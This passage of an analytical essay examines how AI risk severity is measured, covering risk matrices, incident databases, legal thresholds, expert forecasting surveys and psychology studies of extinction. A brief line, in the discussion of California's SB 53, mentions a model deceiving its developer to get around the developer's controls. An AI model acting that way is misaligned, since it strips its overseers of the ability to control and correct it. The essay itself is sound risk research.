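The table does offer a common unit for different harms, at least in its lower levels. Twenty deaths match $200 million and 700 deaths match $7 billion, so one death counts as much as $10 million, which is also Jones's figure for the value of a statistical life. One death also counts as much as about 300 people out of work for a year. Two figures at higher levels don't fit these rates and look like mistakes. Level 4 starts at $40 billion instead of $400 billion, and level 5 starts at 15,000 lost jobs, fewer than at level 3, instead of about a billion.

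The conversion fails at level 6 for a different reason. At $10 million per death, 500 million deaths would come to $5,000 trillion, roughly ten times all the wealth in the world. The table lists $400 trillion, presumably because losses can't exceed the wealth that exists. A scale in dollars therefore reaches its maximum before a scale in deaths does.

### How a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order

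Many industries use matrices like this one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people recommend them especially when there is little or no data, as is the case for superintelligence. But Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, pointed out that hardly anyone had tested whether they improve decisions. Cox showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

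Errors are worst when severe events are less likely than mild ones. In that case, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains in a walk through Cox's proof, a random ranking can beat the matrix. Take a matrix with only four cells, in which probability and severity both run from 0 to 1. A risk is "low" if both numbers are below 0.5, "high" if both are above it, and "medium" otherwise. Risk A has a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15, and risk B has a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35. Their expected harms are

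A: 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09

B: 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14.

B is the larger risk, but the matrix rates B low and A medium. Each risk's two numbers add up to 0.75. If that were true of every risk on the list, every "medium" risk would be smaller than every "low" one, and anyone who followed the matrix would deal with them in the wrong order.

The matrix from Wisakanto and colleagues can make the same mistake about extinction. Suppose one scenario has a 2% chance of killing 4 million people, and another has a 1 in 12,500 chance of killing all 8.2 billion. The matrix rates the first at 8 and the second at 7. The expected deaths are

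0.02 × 4,000,000 = 80,000

for the first and

8,200,000,000 / 12,500 = 656,000

for the second, about eight times as many. The error arises because a step in likelihood stands for a factor of 10, while the step from severity level 5 to level 6 stands for a factor of more than 140. In much of the matrix, either step adds one point.

The highest rating also covers very different risks. A 10% chance of killing 3.5 million people gets a 9, and so does the near-certain death of everyone, although expected deaths are more than 20,000 times higher in the second case. Any harm, even extinction, gets a 0 if its chance is below one in a trillion. This amounts to Monton's proposal to ignore tiny probabilities, with a definite threshold.

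These faults are easier to fix than those of most matrices. Both sets of levels are based on numbers, so an assessor can multiply the estimates directly and use the matrix only to present the results. Wisakanto and colleagues also have assessors log every scenario and their reasoning about it, so nobody has to rely on the rating alone. However, multiplying doesn't help with disempowerment until someone decides how many deaths would be equally bad.

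### What the incident records contain

Levels 1 to 5 have historical examples, but level 6 has only imaginary ones. Records of harm that AI has already caused might provide better examples, and several groups rate these incidents by severity.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, defined five severity grades: negligible, minor, moderate, severe and critical. "Critical" means that many people died or nearly died, or that an incident seriously disrupted money, property, society or politics on a national or global scale. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* lists ratings for 100 incidents. Annotators rated 46 negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and marked 16 as unclear, so at most one was rated critical. Eight of the 100 involved a death.

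The AI Incident Tracker, a newer project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. An AI model reads the reports and rates each type of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the 1,498 incidents in the tracker in June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of them (78%) were at level 1 and 10 were at level 5. For direct environmental damage, only one incident has scored above level 1, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page.

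The few ratings at the top are also the least reliable. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), which described the method, estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from what a person would have given. Errors of that size hardly matter for a level with more than a thousand incidents, but a few misjudged 3s and 4s could make up much of a level with ten. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since reported that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. People submit the reports voluntarily, though, so nobody knows how many incidents are missing.

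Level 5 in the tracker is also far less severe than human extinction. A 2018 incident that harmed airline passengers and crew scores 4 out of 5 for direct physical harm, whereas Wisakanto and colleagues list a plane crash at level 2 out of 6. Even related scales use the word "catastrophic" differently. In a survey of experts, MIT FutureTech used a scale that was also derived from CSET's work, and reserved its fifth level for more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence.

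No AI incident on record has killed a million people, but that is weak evidence about how often one might. If the 1,600 recorded incidents were a fair sample, finding none of that size would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 1 in 530 incidents are that deadly. With hundreds of new incidents a year, that still allows one every few years. The sample isn't fair for this purpose, because it covers only the AI systems built so far. A database also can't contain an extinction, since nobody would be left to report it. The records can help people agree on what a 1, 2 or 3 means, but they can't show how likely the top level is or how much worse it is than the one below.

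Better statistics don't solve this problem. Because the tracker's levels are ordinal, Giudici and colleagues avoid treating the gaps between them as equal and measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the levels. Environmental harm scores highest on their two main indices, although nearly all the incidents caused negligible environmental harm, if any. This is because the indices are high when incidents are concentrated in one level, even the lowest. They warn that a high value doesn't mean greater severity.

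#### Harm that never reaches the top level

Some large harms score low on severity scales because they consist of many small ones. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues designed rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tested them on ten cases. In one case, people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of others without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. In another, about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Each case scored 3 out of 5 in several categories of harm but did not reach 4 in any, and the scale had no way to combine categories. Both reached the highest level of response only because the rules let assessors treat many related events as one.

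The same gap would matter for superintelligence if people lost control gradually. Each decision they handed over to AI might be rated negligible, and no single event would reach level 5.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, grades AI harm in words instead of numbers. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) has three grades for actual harm: AI incidents, serious AI incidents and AI disasters. A disaster is roughly a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may overwhelm its ability to cope. Damage on the scale of a flooded town could qualify, and the end of civilisation would too. Potential harm has only two grades, hazards and serious hazards. A superintelligence that might kill everyone is therefore a serious AI hazard, and so is a system that might cause one serious accident.

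### A scale that ends in certainty

The severity scale in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024), a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, has no open-ended top level. Martin describes ways that people could misuse advanced AI and scores each from 1 to 10 for plausibility and for severity, defined as how likely the scenario is to lead to an existential catastrophe if it happens. A severity of 10 means that catastrophe is certain, so no scenario can rank above it.

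In a scenario called "Misaligned Metrics", companies rush unreliable AI into medicine, welfare offices, courts and finance. It makes mistakes everywhere, and misinformation leaves governments unable to respond. Martin rates the scenario 7 for plausibility, because it continues existing trends, and 2 for severity, because the direct damage is small even though it could make other disasters more likely. The scores can't be multiplied to give a 14% chance of catastrophe by this route, because only the 10 has a definite meaning. Martin says the scores come from intuition and serve only to pick out scenarios that deserve more research.

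The scale has a fixed maximum because, like Bostrom's maxipok rule, it doesn't measure the size of the harm. Taken literally, the definition would give the lowest score to a war that killed half of humanity, as long as the survivors were sure to recover. Martin applies it less strictly, and mentions mass death and the collapse of states when explaining the 2 for "Misaligned Metrics". Martin also writes that a stable totalitarian regime could slide into suffering worse than extinction, but a scenario certain to end that way would get a 10, the same score as one certain to end in painless extinction.

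Martin gives question marks instead of scores to one group of scenarios, in which the future looks fine to the people living in it but contains, for example, suffering digital minds or values that nobody can improve any more. Their severity depends partly on philosophical assumptions, such as whether preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness.

### Thresholds in law and company policy

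Most AI laws set a single severity threshold and attach duties to whatever lies above it, rather than using a scale. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at an incident that kills or badly injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion worth of property, according to Gomez and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion, but the governor signed the act only after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

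The European Union's AI Act sets a much lower threshold. Serious harm to one person's health can be enough to count as a "serious incident" that a company must report. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how companies can comply with the Act, lists four main areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The code doesn't specify a number of deaths for any of them, and it lets companies define their own levels of risk.

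Some AI companies have used higher figures. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 covered "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023 and since revised, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework set its thresholds by what a model can do, such as how much it would help somebody attack computer networks, rather than by a death toll. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that companies' safety frameworks generally rely on such capability tests. Chin's own example of a catastrophic risk is one that could kill several million people, tens of thousands of times the 50 deaths in California's threshold.

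California's threshold falls within level 2 of the table from Wisakanto and colleagues, by both people harmed and money lost, and OpenAI's "thousands" falls within level 3. The companies and legislators have therefore set their thresholds well within the range of historical disasters, where people have a fair idea of what the numbers mean.

A threshold only sets the point at which a duty begins, so it needs no upper limit. A company that has to assess any risk of more than 50 casualties also has to assess the risk of extinction, and nobody needs to decide how much worse extinction is. Legislators who disagree completely about the value of future generations can therefore vote for the same threshold. This is an advantage over any scale that tries to rank the worst outcomes.

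The cost appears when a company has to choose between two risks above the line. Suppose it has the money for one of two safety projects. The first cuts the chance of an accident that kills 60 people from 3% to 1%. The second cuts the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people from 1% to 0.5%. If the company just wants to avoid crossing California's threshold, it should choose the first, which removes two percentage points of risk instead of half a point. But the first project saves

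0.02 × 60 = 1.2

lives on average, and the second saves

0.005 × 1,000,000,000 = 5,000,000.

The law doesn't require the company to choose the first project, but the threshold gives it no reason to choose the second. OpenAI's 2025 framework did have two levels of capability. A model reached "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. The levels differed by how new the danger was, not how many people it could kill, so the framework wouldn't settle this choice either.

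Thresholds based on harm are also reached too late to prevent catastrophes that people can stop only at the beginning. Gomez and colleagues point out that the reporting rules in SB 53 and the EU AI Act mostly apply only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, for instance, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The company may also never learn of the harm, because it happens outside its own systems.

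SB 53 makes one exception, for a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. Gomez and colleagues would go further and require an immediate response whenever an AI gives somebody help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model's weights are stolen or a developer loses control of a model, even if nobody has been hurt. They took the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Officials who follow such a rule don't have to estimate how bad the outcome would be.

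## Surveys in which experts rate the future impact of AI

Legislators can set a threshold without deciding how much worse the worst outcomes are. Several surveys have asked experts to rate the whole range of outcomes, usually by dividing 100% probability among the levels of a scale. The results depend heavily on the top level, which has no upper limit in most of them.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

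The Forecasting Research Institute has run a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, of whom about 40% work in computer science, 35% in policy, 15% in industry and 10% in economics. Members of the public and superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments) answer the same questions.

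In the first wave, panelists estimated the probability that AI would be at each level of the Technological Richter Scale, from 5 to 10, at the end of 2040. They had to judge AI's "net impact on human society as compared to the impact of past technological events". The survey described level 10 as an "epoch-defining event that alters the fate of the planet" and gave the rise of humans as its example.

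The word "net" is awkward here because Silver's scale rates only the size of a change, while a net impact is usually what remains after subtracting the harm from the benefit. A panelist who expected AI to cure most diseases and destroy most democracies could choose a high level because both changes are enormous, or a lower one because they partly cancel out.

In wave 1, experts gave a 63% chance of level 8 or above and a 32% chance of level 9 or above. The public gave a 22% chance of level 9 or above. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in wave 8, in April and May 2026, and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

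| Level reached by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8, technology of the century | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | 24% | 23% |
| 10, epoch-defining event | 11% | 8.5% |

Among people who answered both times, the mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The share of these experts who thought level 8 was the most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

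### Why the mean level misleads

A mean of 8.06 sounds as if experts expect AI to matter about as much as electricity. That is a fair description of a typical forecast, but not of the expected impact. If each level stands for ten times the impact of the one below, and we count level 8 as 1, the experts' forecasts in wave 8 imply an expected impact of

0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 = 13.75.

Levels 7 and below add at most 0.03 to the total, which is about 13.8. This total corresponds to level 9.1 and is 12 times the impact of a technology at level 8.06. Level 10 accounts for 80% of the total, although experts gave that level only an 11% chance.

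A change in the mean is just as hard to interpret. Among the experts, the mean rose by 0.2, which is the effect of moving ten percentage points of probability up two levels, whichever levels those are. A move from level 5 to level 7 would raise the expected impact by about 0.01, while a move from level 8 to level 10 would raise it by 9.9, about a thousand times as much.

The open top matters even more. Suppose a tenth of the probability at level 10 really belongs at level 11. The expected impact becomes

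0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.099 × 100 + 0.011 × 1,000 ≈ 23.7,

which is about level 9.4. If the same 1.1% belongs at level 12, the result is about 10.1. If it belongs at level 21, where a technology that transformed the whole galaxy would go, the result is about 19. The survey gave panelists no way to say which they had in mind, so their forecasts are compatible with all of these figures.

These calculations use tenfold steps, but LEAP told panelists only that the scale was "roughly logarithmic". If each step were threefold, the result would be about 8.7, and level 10 would account for a little under half of the expected impact, still a large share but much smaller than with tenfold steps.

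Using the median avoids the problem. Experts gave a 30% chance to level 7 or below and a 65% chance to level 8 or below, so the median is level 8 regardless of how large the steps between levels are or how far level 10 extends. But the median ignores how large the most extreme outcomes are, so it can't help anyone decide how much to spend on preventing or pursuing them.

The 11% is also hard to interpret because it is an average over people. Nearly every expert may have given level 10 about 11%, or most may have given it almost nothing and a few more than half. On the questions where LEAP's forecasters could express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51% of the total variation. A minority of the panel may therefore account for most of the expected impact.

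The 2040 deadline also excludes much of what experts expect from very advanced AI. Wave 8 included questions about artificial general intelligence, defined as affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100 and, if that happened, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Together these figures imply only about a 20% chance by 2039, even though this kind of AI is less demanding than superintelligence. The 11% is therefore a forecast of how far AI will have changed the world by 2040, and someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 could reasonably give level 10 a probability near zero.

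### A disputed question and the limits of scoring

For another wave 1 question, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for actual progress. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute originally reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but critics pointed out that a share of panelists isn't a probability.

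The difference can be large. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, 90% of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, 15% will choose "rapid" anyway. The expert should then answer

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%.

Someone who misread the question would have answered 20%, and nobody can tell from the published figures how many people did. The institute corrected its report after the criticism. It had asked about the panel so it could score the forecasts in 2030, when people may still disagree about how fast progress has been.

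The Technological Richter Scale question avoids this criticism because it asks directly about AI's impact. But the institute considers the question "inherently subjective" and so won't score it, which means nobody will find out which panelists were right. The criticism partly applies to the question about artificial general intelligence, since an expert might believe that such AI will exist but that the panel won't agree that it does.

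An online post from the same dispute, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), gives a more extreme example. In a survey on existential risk that the institute published in 2023, the wording of a question changed people's estimated probability by a factor of 750,000, which is almost six steps on a scale where each step is a factor of ten.

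Where LEAP's forecasts can be checked, progress has often been faster than the median expert expected. In wave 4, the median forecast for a set of hard programming problems was 14% accuracy in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of these problems soon after the survey closed. In wave 8, the median expert forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by early May, before the survey closed. This is a reason to think the panel underestimates what AI will be able to do. It is weaker evidence about the Richter scale forecasts, because society may take decades to adopt what AI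 can already do.

### Forecasts of catastrophes and benefits

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Experts answered this question in Wave 9 of the survey, in May and June 2026.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
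|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, but in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

This category also has no separate level for extinction, but its range is much narrower. With today's population, it runs from 820 million to 8.2 billion deaths, a factor of ten. A 10% chance of such a catastrophe therefore means between 82 million and 820 million expected deaths. The drawback of this precision is that the question leaves out future generations and any future in which people survive but permanently lose control.

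Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave such a catastrophe a 5% chance by 2050, less than half the average of 11% that experts gave level 10 by 2040. Comparing a median with an average is rough, but it suggests that many panelists were thinking of something other than mass death when they chose level 10, though it doesn't show whether that was something good.

Forecasters also disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Some who gave higher shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in everything that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the main dangers unrelated to AI would remain serious. Two people could therefore expect the same disasters and still rate AI's impact very differently.

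The panel considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance, and the public gave 35%. The two thresholds are far from equivalent, because $100 billion corresponds to 10,000 deaths at the usual value of $10 million per death.

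In wave 10 of its survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the benefits of AI. According to *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. With rapid progress, advanced economies would grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades.

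Yet the forecasters expected hardly any change in life satisfaction. In a worldwide poll, people rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the average in 2025 was 5.44. Most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, and none was above 6.1 in any scenario. Many forecasters pointed out that the financial crisis, the pandemic and inflation had barely moved the average.

The forecasters may be right that wealth won't make people much happier. But people may also judge their lives by what seems possible at the time, so the standard for a 10 would rise as life improves. The rating also leaves out how long people live. An American who lives to 95 instead of 79 has 16 more years, which could be worth a great deal even if their rating never changes. Life satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how good a superintelligent future would be, although its scale has clear endpoints and many people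 have used it.

### Twenty-four risks on five levels

The severity scale that MIT FutureTech used comes from a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own.

The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those within their expertise. For each one they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was in the next five years. They did this once on the assumption that nobody took extra precautions against AI risks and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones. Without extra precautions, these five risks had the highest average severity:

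| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The averages are almost identical, even though experts thought dangerous capabilities were about 1.7 times as likely as false information to cause catastrophic harm. As with LEAP's mean level, averaging the level numbers hides differences at the top of the scale.

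Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With precautions, the chance fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities, 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 7% for competition, but it did not fall below 5% for any risk.

It is tempting to combine these figures into one chance of catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't ask for one. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be

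1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%.

If the risks were so closely linked that they would all lead to the same catastrophe, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk.

#### What counts as catastrophic

The top level for physical harm starts at a million deaths and has no upper limit, so deaths alone can vary more than 8,000-fold within it. If every catastrophe killed people, the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities could mean anywhere from 215,000 to about 1.8 billion expected deaths.

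But a catastrophe on this scale needn't kill anyone. According to MIT FutureTech, the top level also starts at $100 billion of financial loss or property damage, and includes a total surveillance state and the global collapse of democracy. Experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. Hurricane Katrina, with $125 billion of damage, would be catastrophic on this scale, although its deaths alone would put it one level lower. At $10 million per death, a million deaths would match $10 trillion, so the limit for money is a hundred times easier to reach than the one for deaths. (A loss of between $10 billion and $100 billion doesn't fall into any level.)

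Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever type of harm was easiest to picture. They also point out that participants in forecasting tournaments gave catastrophes killing 800 million people a probability of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

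LEAP's results give another reason to doubt the 21.5%. The median expert there gave a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if one happened, a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The experts in the Delphi study gave a higher probability to catastrophic harm from a single risk, within a shorter time, even though their scale required a million deaths where LEAP required 50. They may have been more worried than LEAP's experts, or many of them may have been thinking of harms such as surveillance and the loss of democracy, which LEAP's question didn't cover. Either way, the 21.5% is weak evidence about how likely AI is to kill a million people, and even weaker evidence about how likely it is to cause extinction.

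The survey's ten types of harm also left out harm to AI systems, which matters for futures full of digital minds. Saeri and colleagues still asked experts to rate the risk of mistreating AI systems, and told them to adapt the column for human and civil rights. The experts found this so hard that the researchers left these ratings out of their main charts.

The severity ratings also did not match experts' top concerns. When experts could choose three top concerns from the full list of 24 risks, excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth, though it ranked twentieth by severity. One possible reason is that the severity scale doesn't measure something experts care about. Another is that experts could choose top concerns outside their expertise.

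### From extremely good to extremely bad

Since 2016, AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers have included a scale that covers both good and bad outcomes. The subtitle of the newest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2024), describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". For the larger 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

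Researchers had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity: extremely good (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

The median researcher gave a 10% chance to an extremely good outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one. The average probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 9%, down from 14% in 2022, and 38% of researchers gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Almost two thirds of all respondents gave both extremes some probability, which fits Mowshowitz's and Silver's view that very advanced AI could turn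 out well or badly.

The five categories have no numerical values, so they don't show whether these odds are favourable. Suppose only the two extremes matter and we measure both from the neutral category. With the 2023 odds of 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, the gamble is favourable unless the bad outcome is more than twice as bad as the good one is good. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports medians of 20% and 5% from the 2016 survey, so the bad outcome would have had to be more than four times as bad to make the gamble unfavourable. Someone who thinks extinction is three times as bad as rapid flourishing is good would therefore have accepted the 2016 odds but not the 2023 ones.

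The two extreme categories also have different thresholds. A few decades of quickly improving lives might count as extremely good, and so would a galaxy of happy people. The example of an extremely bad outcome is the end of humanity, though a future of astronomical suffering would have to go in the same category. If researchers used the examples as a guide, an extremely good outcome was easier to reach, which may partly explain why they gave it the higher probability.

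The same survey also asked researchers to rate 11 possible problems on a scale of concern, which is even harder to interpret. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% of researchers saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh. Grace and colleagues note that a problem may seem concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that the answers don't show which. The ranking therefore doesn't mean that researchers think deepfakes would be worse than a misaligned AI.

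To learn more about the extremely bad category, Grace and colleagues also asked each researcher one of three questions about extinction. The simplest was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was also 5%, and Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes researchers imagined were of this kind.

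According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers gave an average probability of 16.2% to human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, but only 9% to all extremely bad outcomes. If such disempowerment is extremely bad, the second figure should be at least as high as the first. Some researchers may not think disempowerment is that bad. Others may have given extinction a lower probability when it was one of five categories that had to add up to 100% than when they estimated it alone.

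## Experiments on how people judge extinction and very large losses

The AI researchers' inconsistent answers about disempowerment may partly come from the wording of the questions. They may also arise because people can't reliably use the far end of even a well-designed scale. Psychologists have tested this by asking people to compare extinction with smaller catastrophes, and large numbers of victims with small ones.

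### Parfit's three outcomes

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the first war or the one between the two wars. He expected most people to choose the first difference, which accounts for nearly all the deaths. He thought the second was greater, because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would end humanity's future.

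The comparison requires more than ranking the outcomes. If peace scores 100 and extinction 0, people who think the first difference is greater put the 99% war below 50, while those who choose the second put it above 50. If only deaths mattered, that war would score 1. If we also count the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's lowest estimate and assume that the survivors recover, it would score more than 99.999.

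Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a similar question to the public. They lowered the death toll in the non-extinction catastrophe to 80%, to make recovery more plausible, and didn't say what caused the catastrophe. Participants first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and extinction. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, usually more than 80% of participants, then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% dying and extinction. The table shows how many chose the second difference, which means they found extinction uniquely bad.

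| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

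The samples had 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 people, and each person saw only one version. Parfit was right about what most people would choose. Schubert and colleagues think people concentrate on the victims in the basic version, because more of them chose the second difference when the catastrophe killed zebras or made people sterile. (In the American sample, the rise for sterility could be due to chance.)

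Some of the disagreement with Parfit may be about facts. In the basic version, participants had to guess whether the survivors would recover and what the future would be like. Anyone who doubts a recovery should choose the first difference, even if they care about the future as much as Parfit did. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, the average person expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, and those who expected a better future rated extinction as worse. The last version removed both uncertainties by specifying a full recovery and a world without war, crime or sadness.

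Participants may have inferred from the reminder about long-term consequences which answer the researchers wanted. Even so, about half of the British participants and most of the American participants who saw the reminder chose the first difference.

These answers don't show how much worse than near-extinction people think extinction is. Someone who finds the second difference slightly larger gives the same answer as someone who finds it a million times larger. The answers also can't show who is right. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they thought harder, since participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking chose the second difference more often. But people who are good at such tests can still be wrong about ethics. The 86% among people devoted to reducing existential risk is no better evidence, because their view of extinction may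 be why they took up the cause.

### How bad and how urgent

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rate how bad extinction within the next 100 years would be, from 1 (not bad at all) to 7 (extremely bad). The average was 5.56, but views varied widely, and about a quarter of participants chose the midpoint or lower. The average therefore doesn't show that people generally think extinction is slightly less than extremely bad. Participants who chose 7 also couldn't have rated a future of endless suffering as worse on the same scale.

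The ratings also depend on how people imagine extinction happening. Most participants pictured a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, and considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one. When shown a list of reasons why extinction might be bad, they gave most weight to the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. People seem to care about the future when a question mentions it, which fits the effect of the reminder in the earlier experiment.

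Extinction also appears to be a higher priority when people are asked about it on its own than when they compare it with other problems. In one study, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When another group of Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

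Coleman and colleagues also asked participants how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. The median estimates of the actual chance were lower, at 5% and 15%.

None of these experiments tested extinction by AI separately. Schubert and colleagues named no cause, and Coleman and colleagues mentioned AI only in some questions, as one example alongside nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. They recommend that future studies compare questions about extinction in general with questions about a single cause. The cause could well matter, because a superintelligence that killed everyone might survive as humanity's successor, or might destroy all other life too.

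### Scope insensitivity

Scope insensitivity is the tendency for people's concern to grow much more slowly than the size of the problem, or not at all. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) found that people judged a programme more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk overall, even though it saved the same number. Saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 (41%) seemed better than saving 4,500 out of 250,000 (less than 2%). The researchers called this "psychophysical numbing", by analogy with how people find it harder to notice a change in a light or a sound the stronger it already is.

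Numbing could help explain the answers to Parfit's question. If 80% of people are already dead, the deaths of the rest may seem like a small addition. But Schubert and colleagues' experiments can't confirm this. The first difference in their question involves four times as many deaths as the second, so people who valued every life equally and ignored the future would also choose the first difference.

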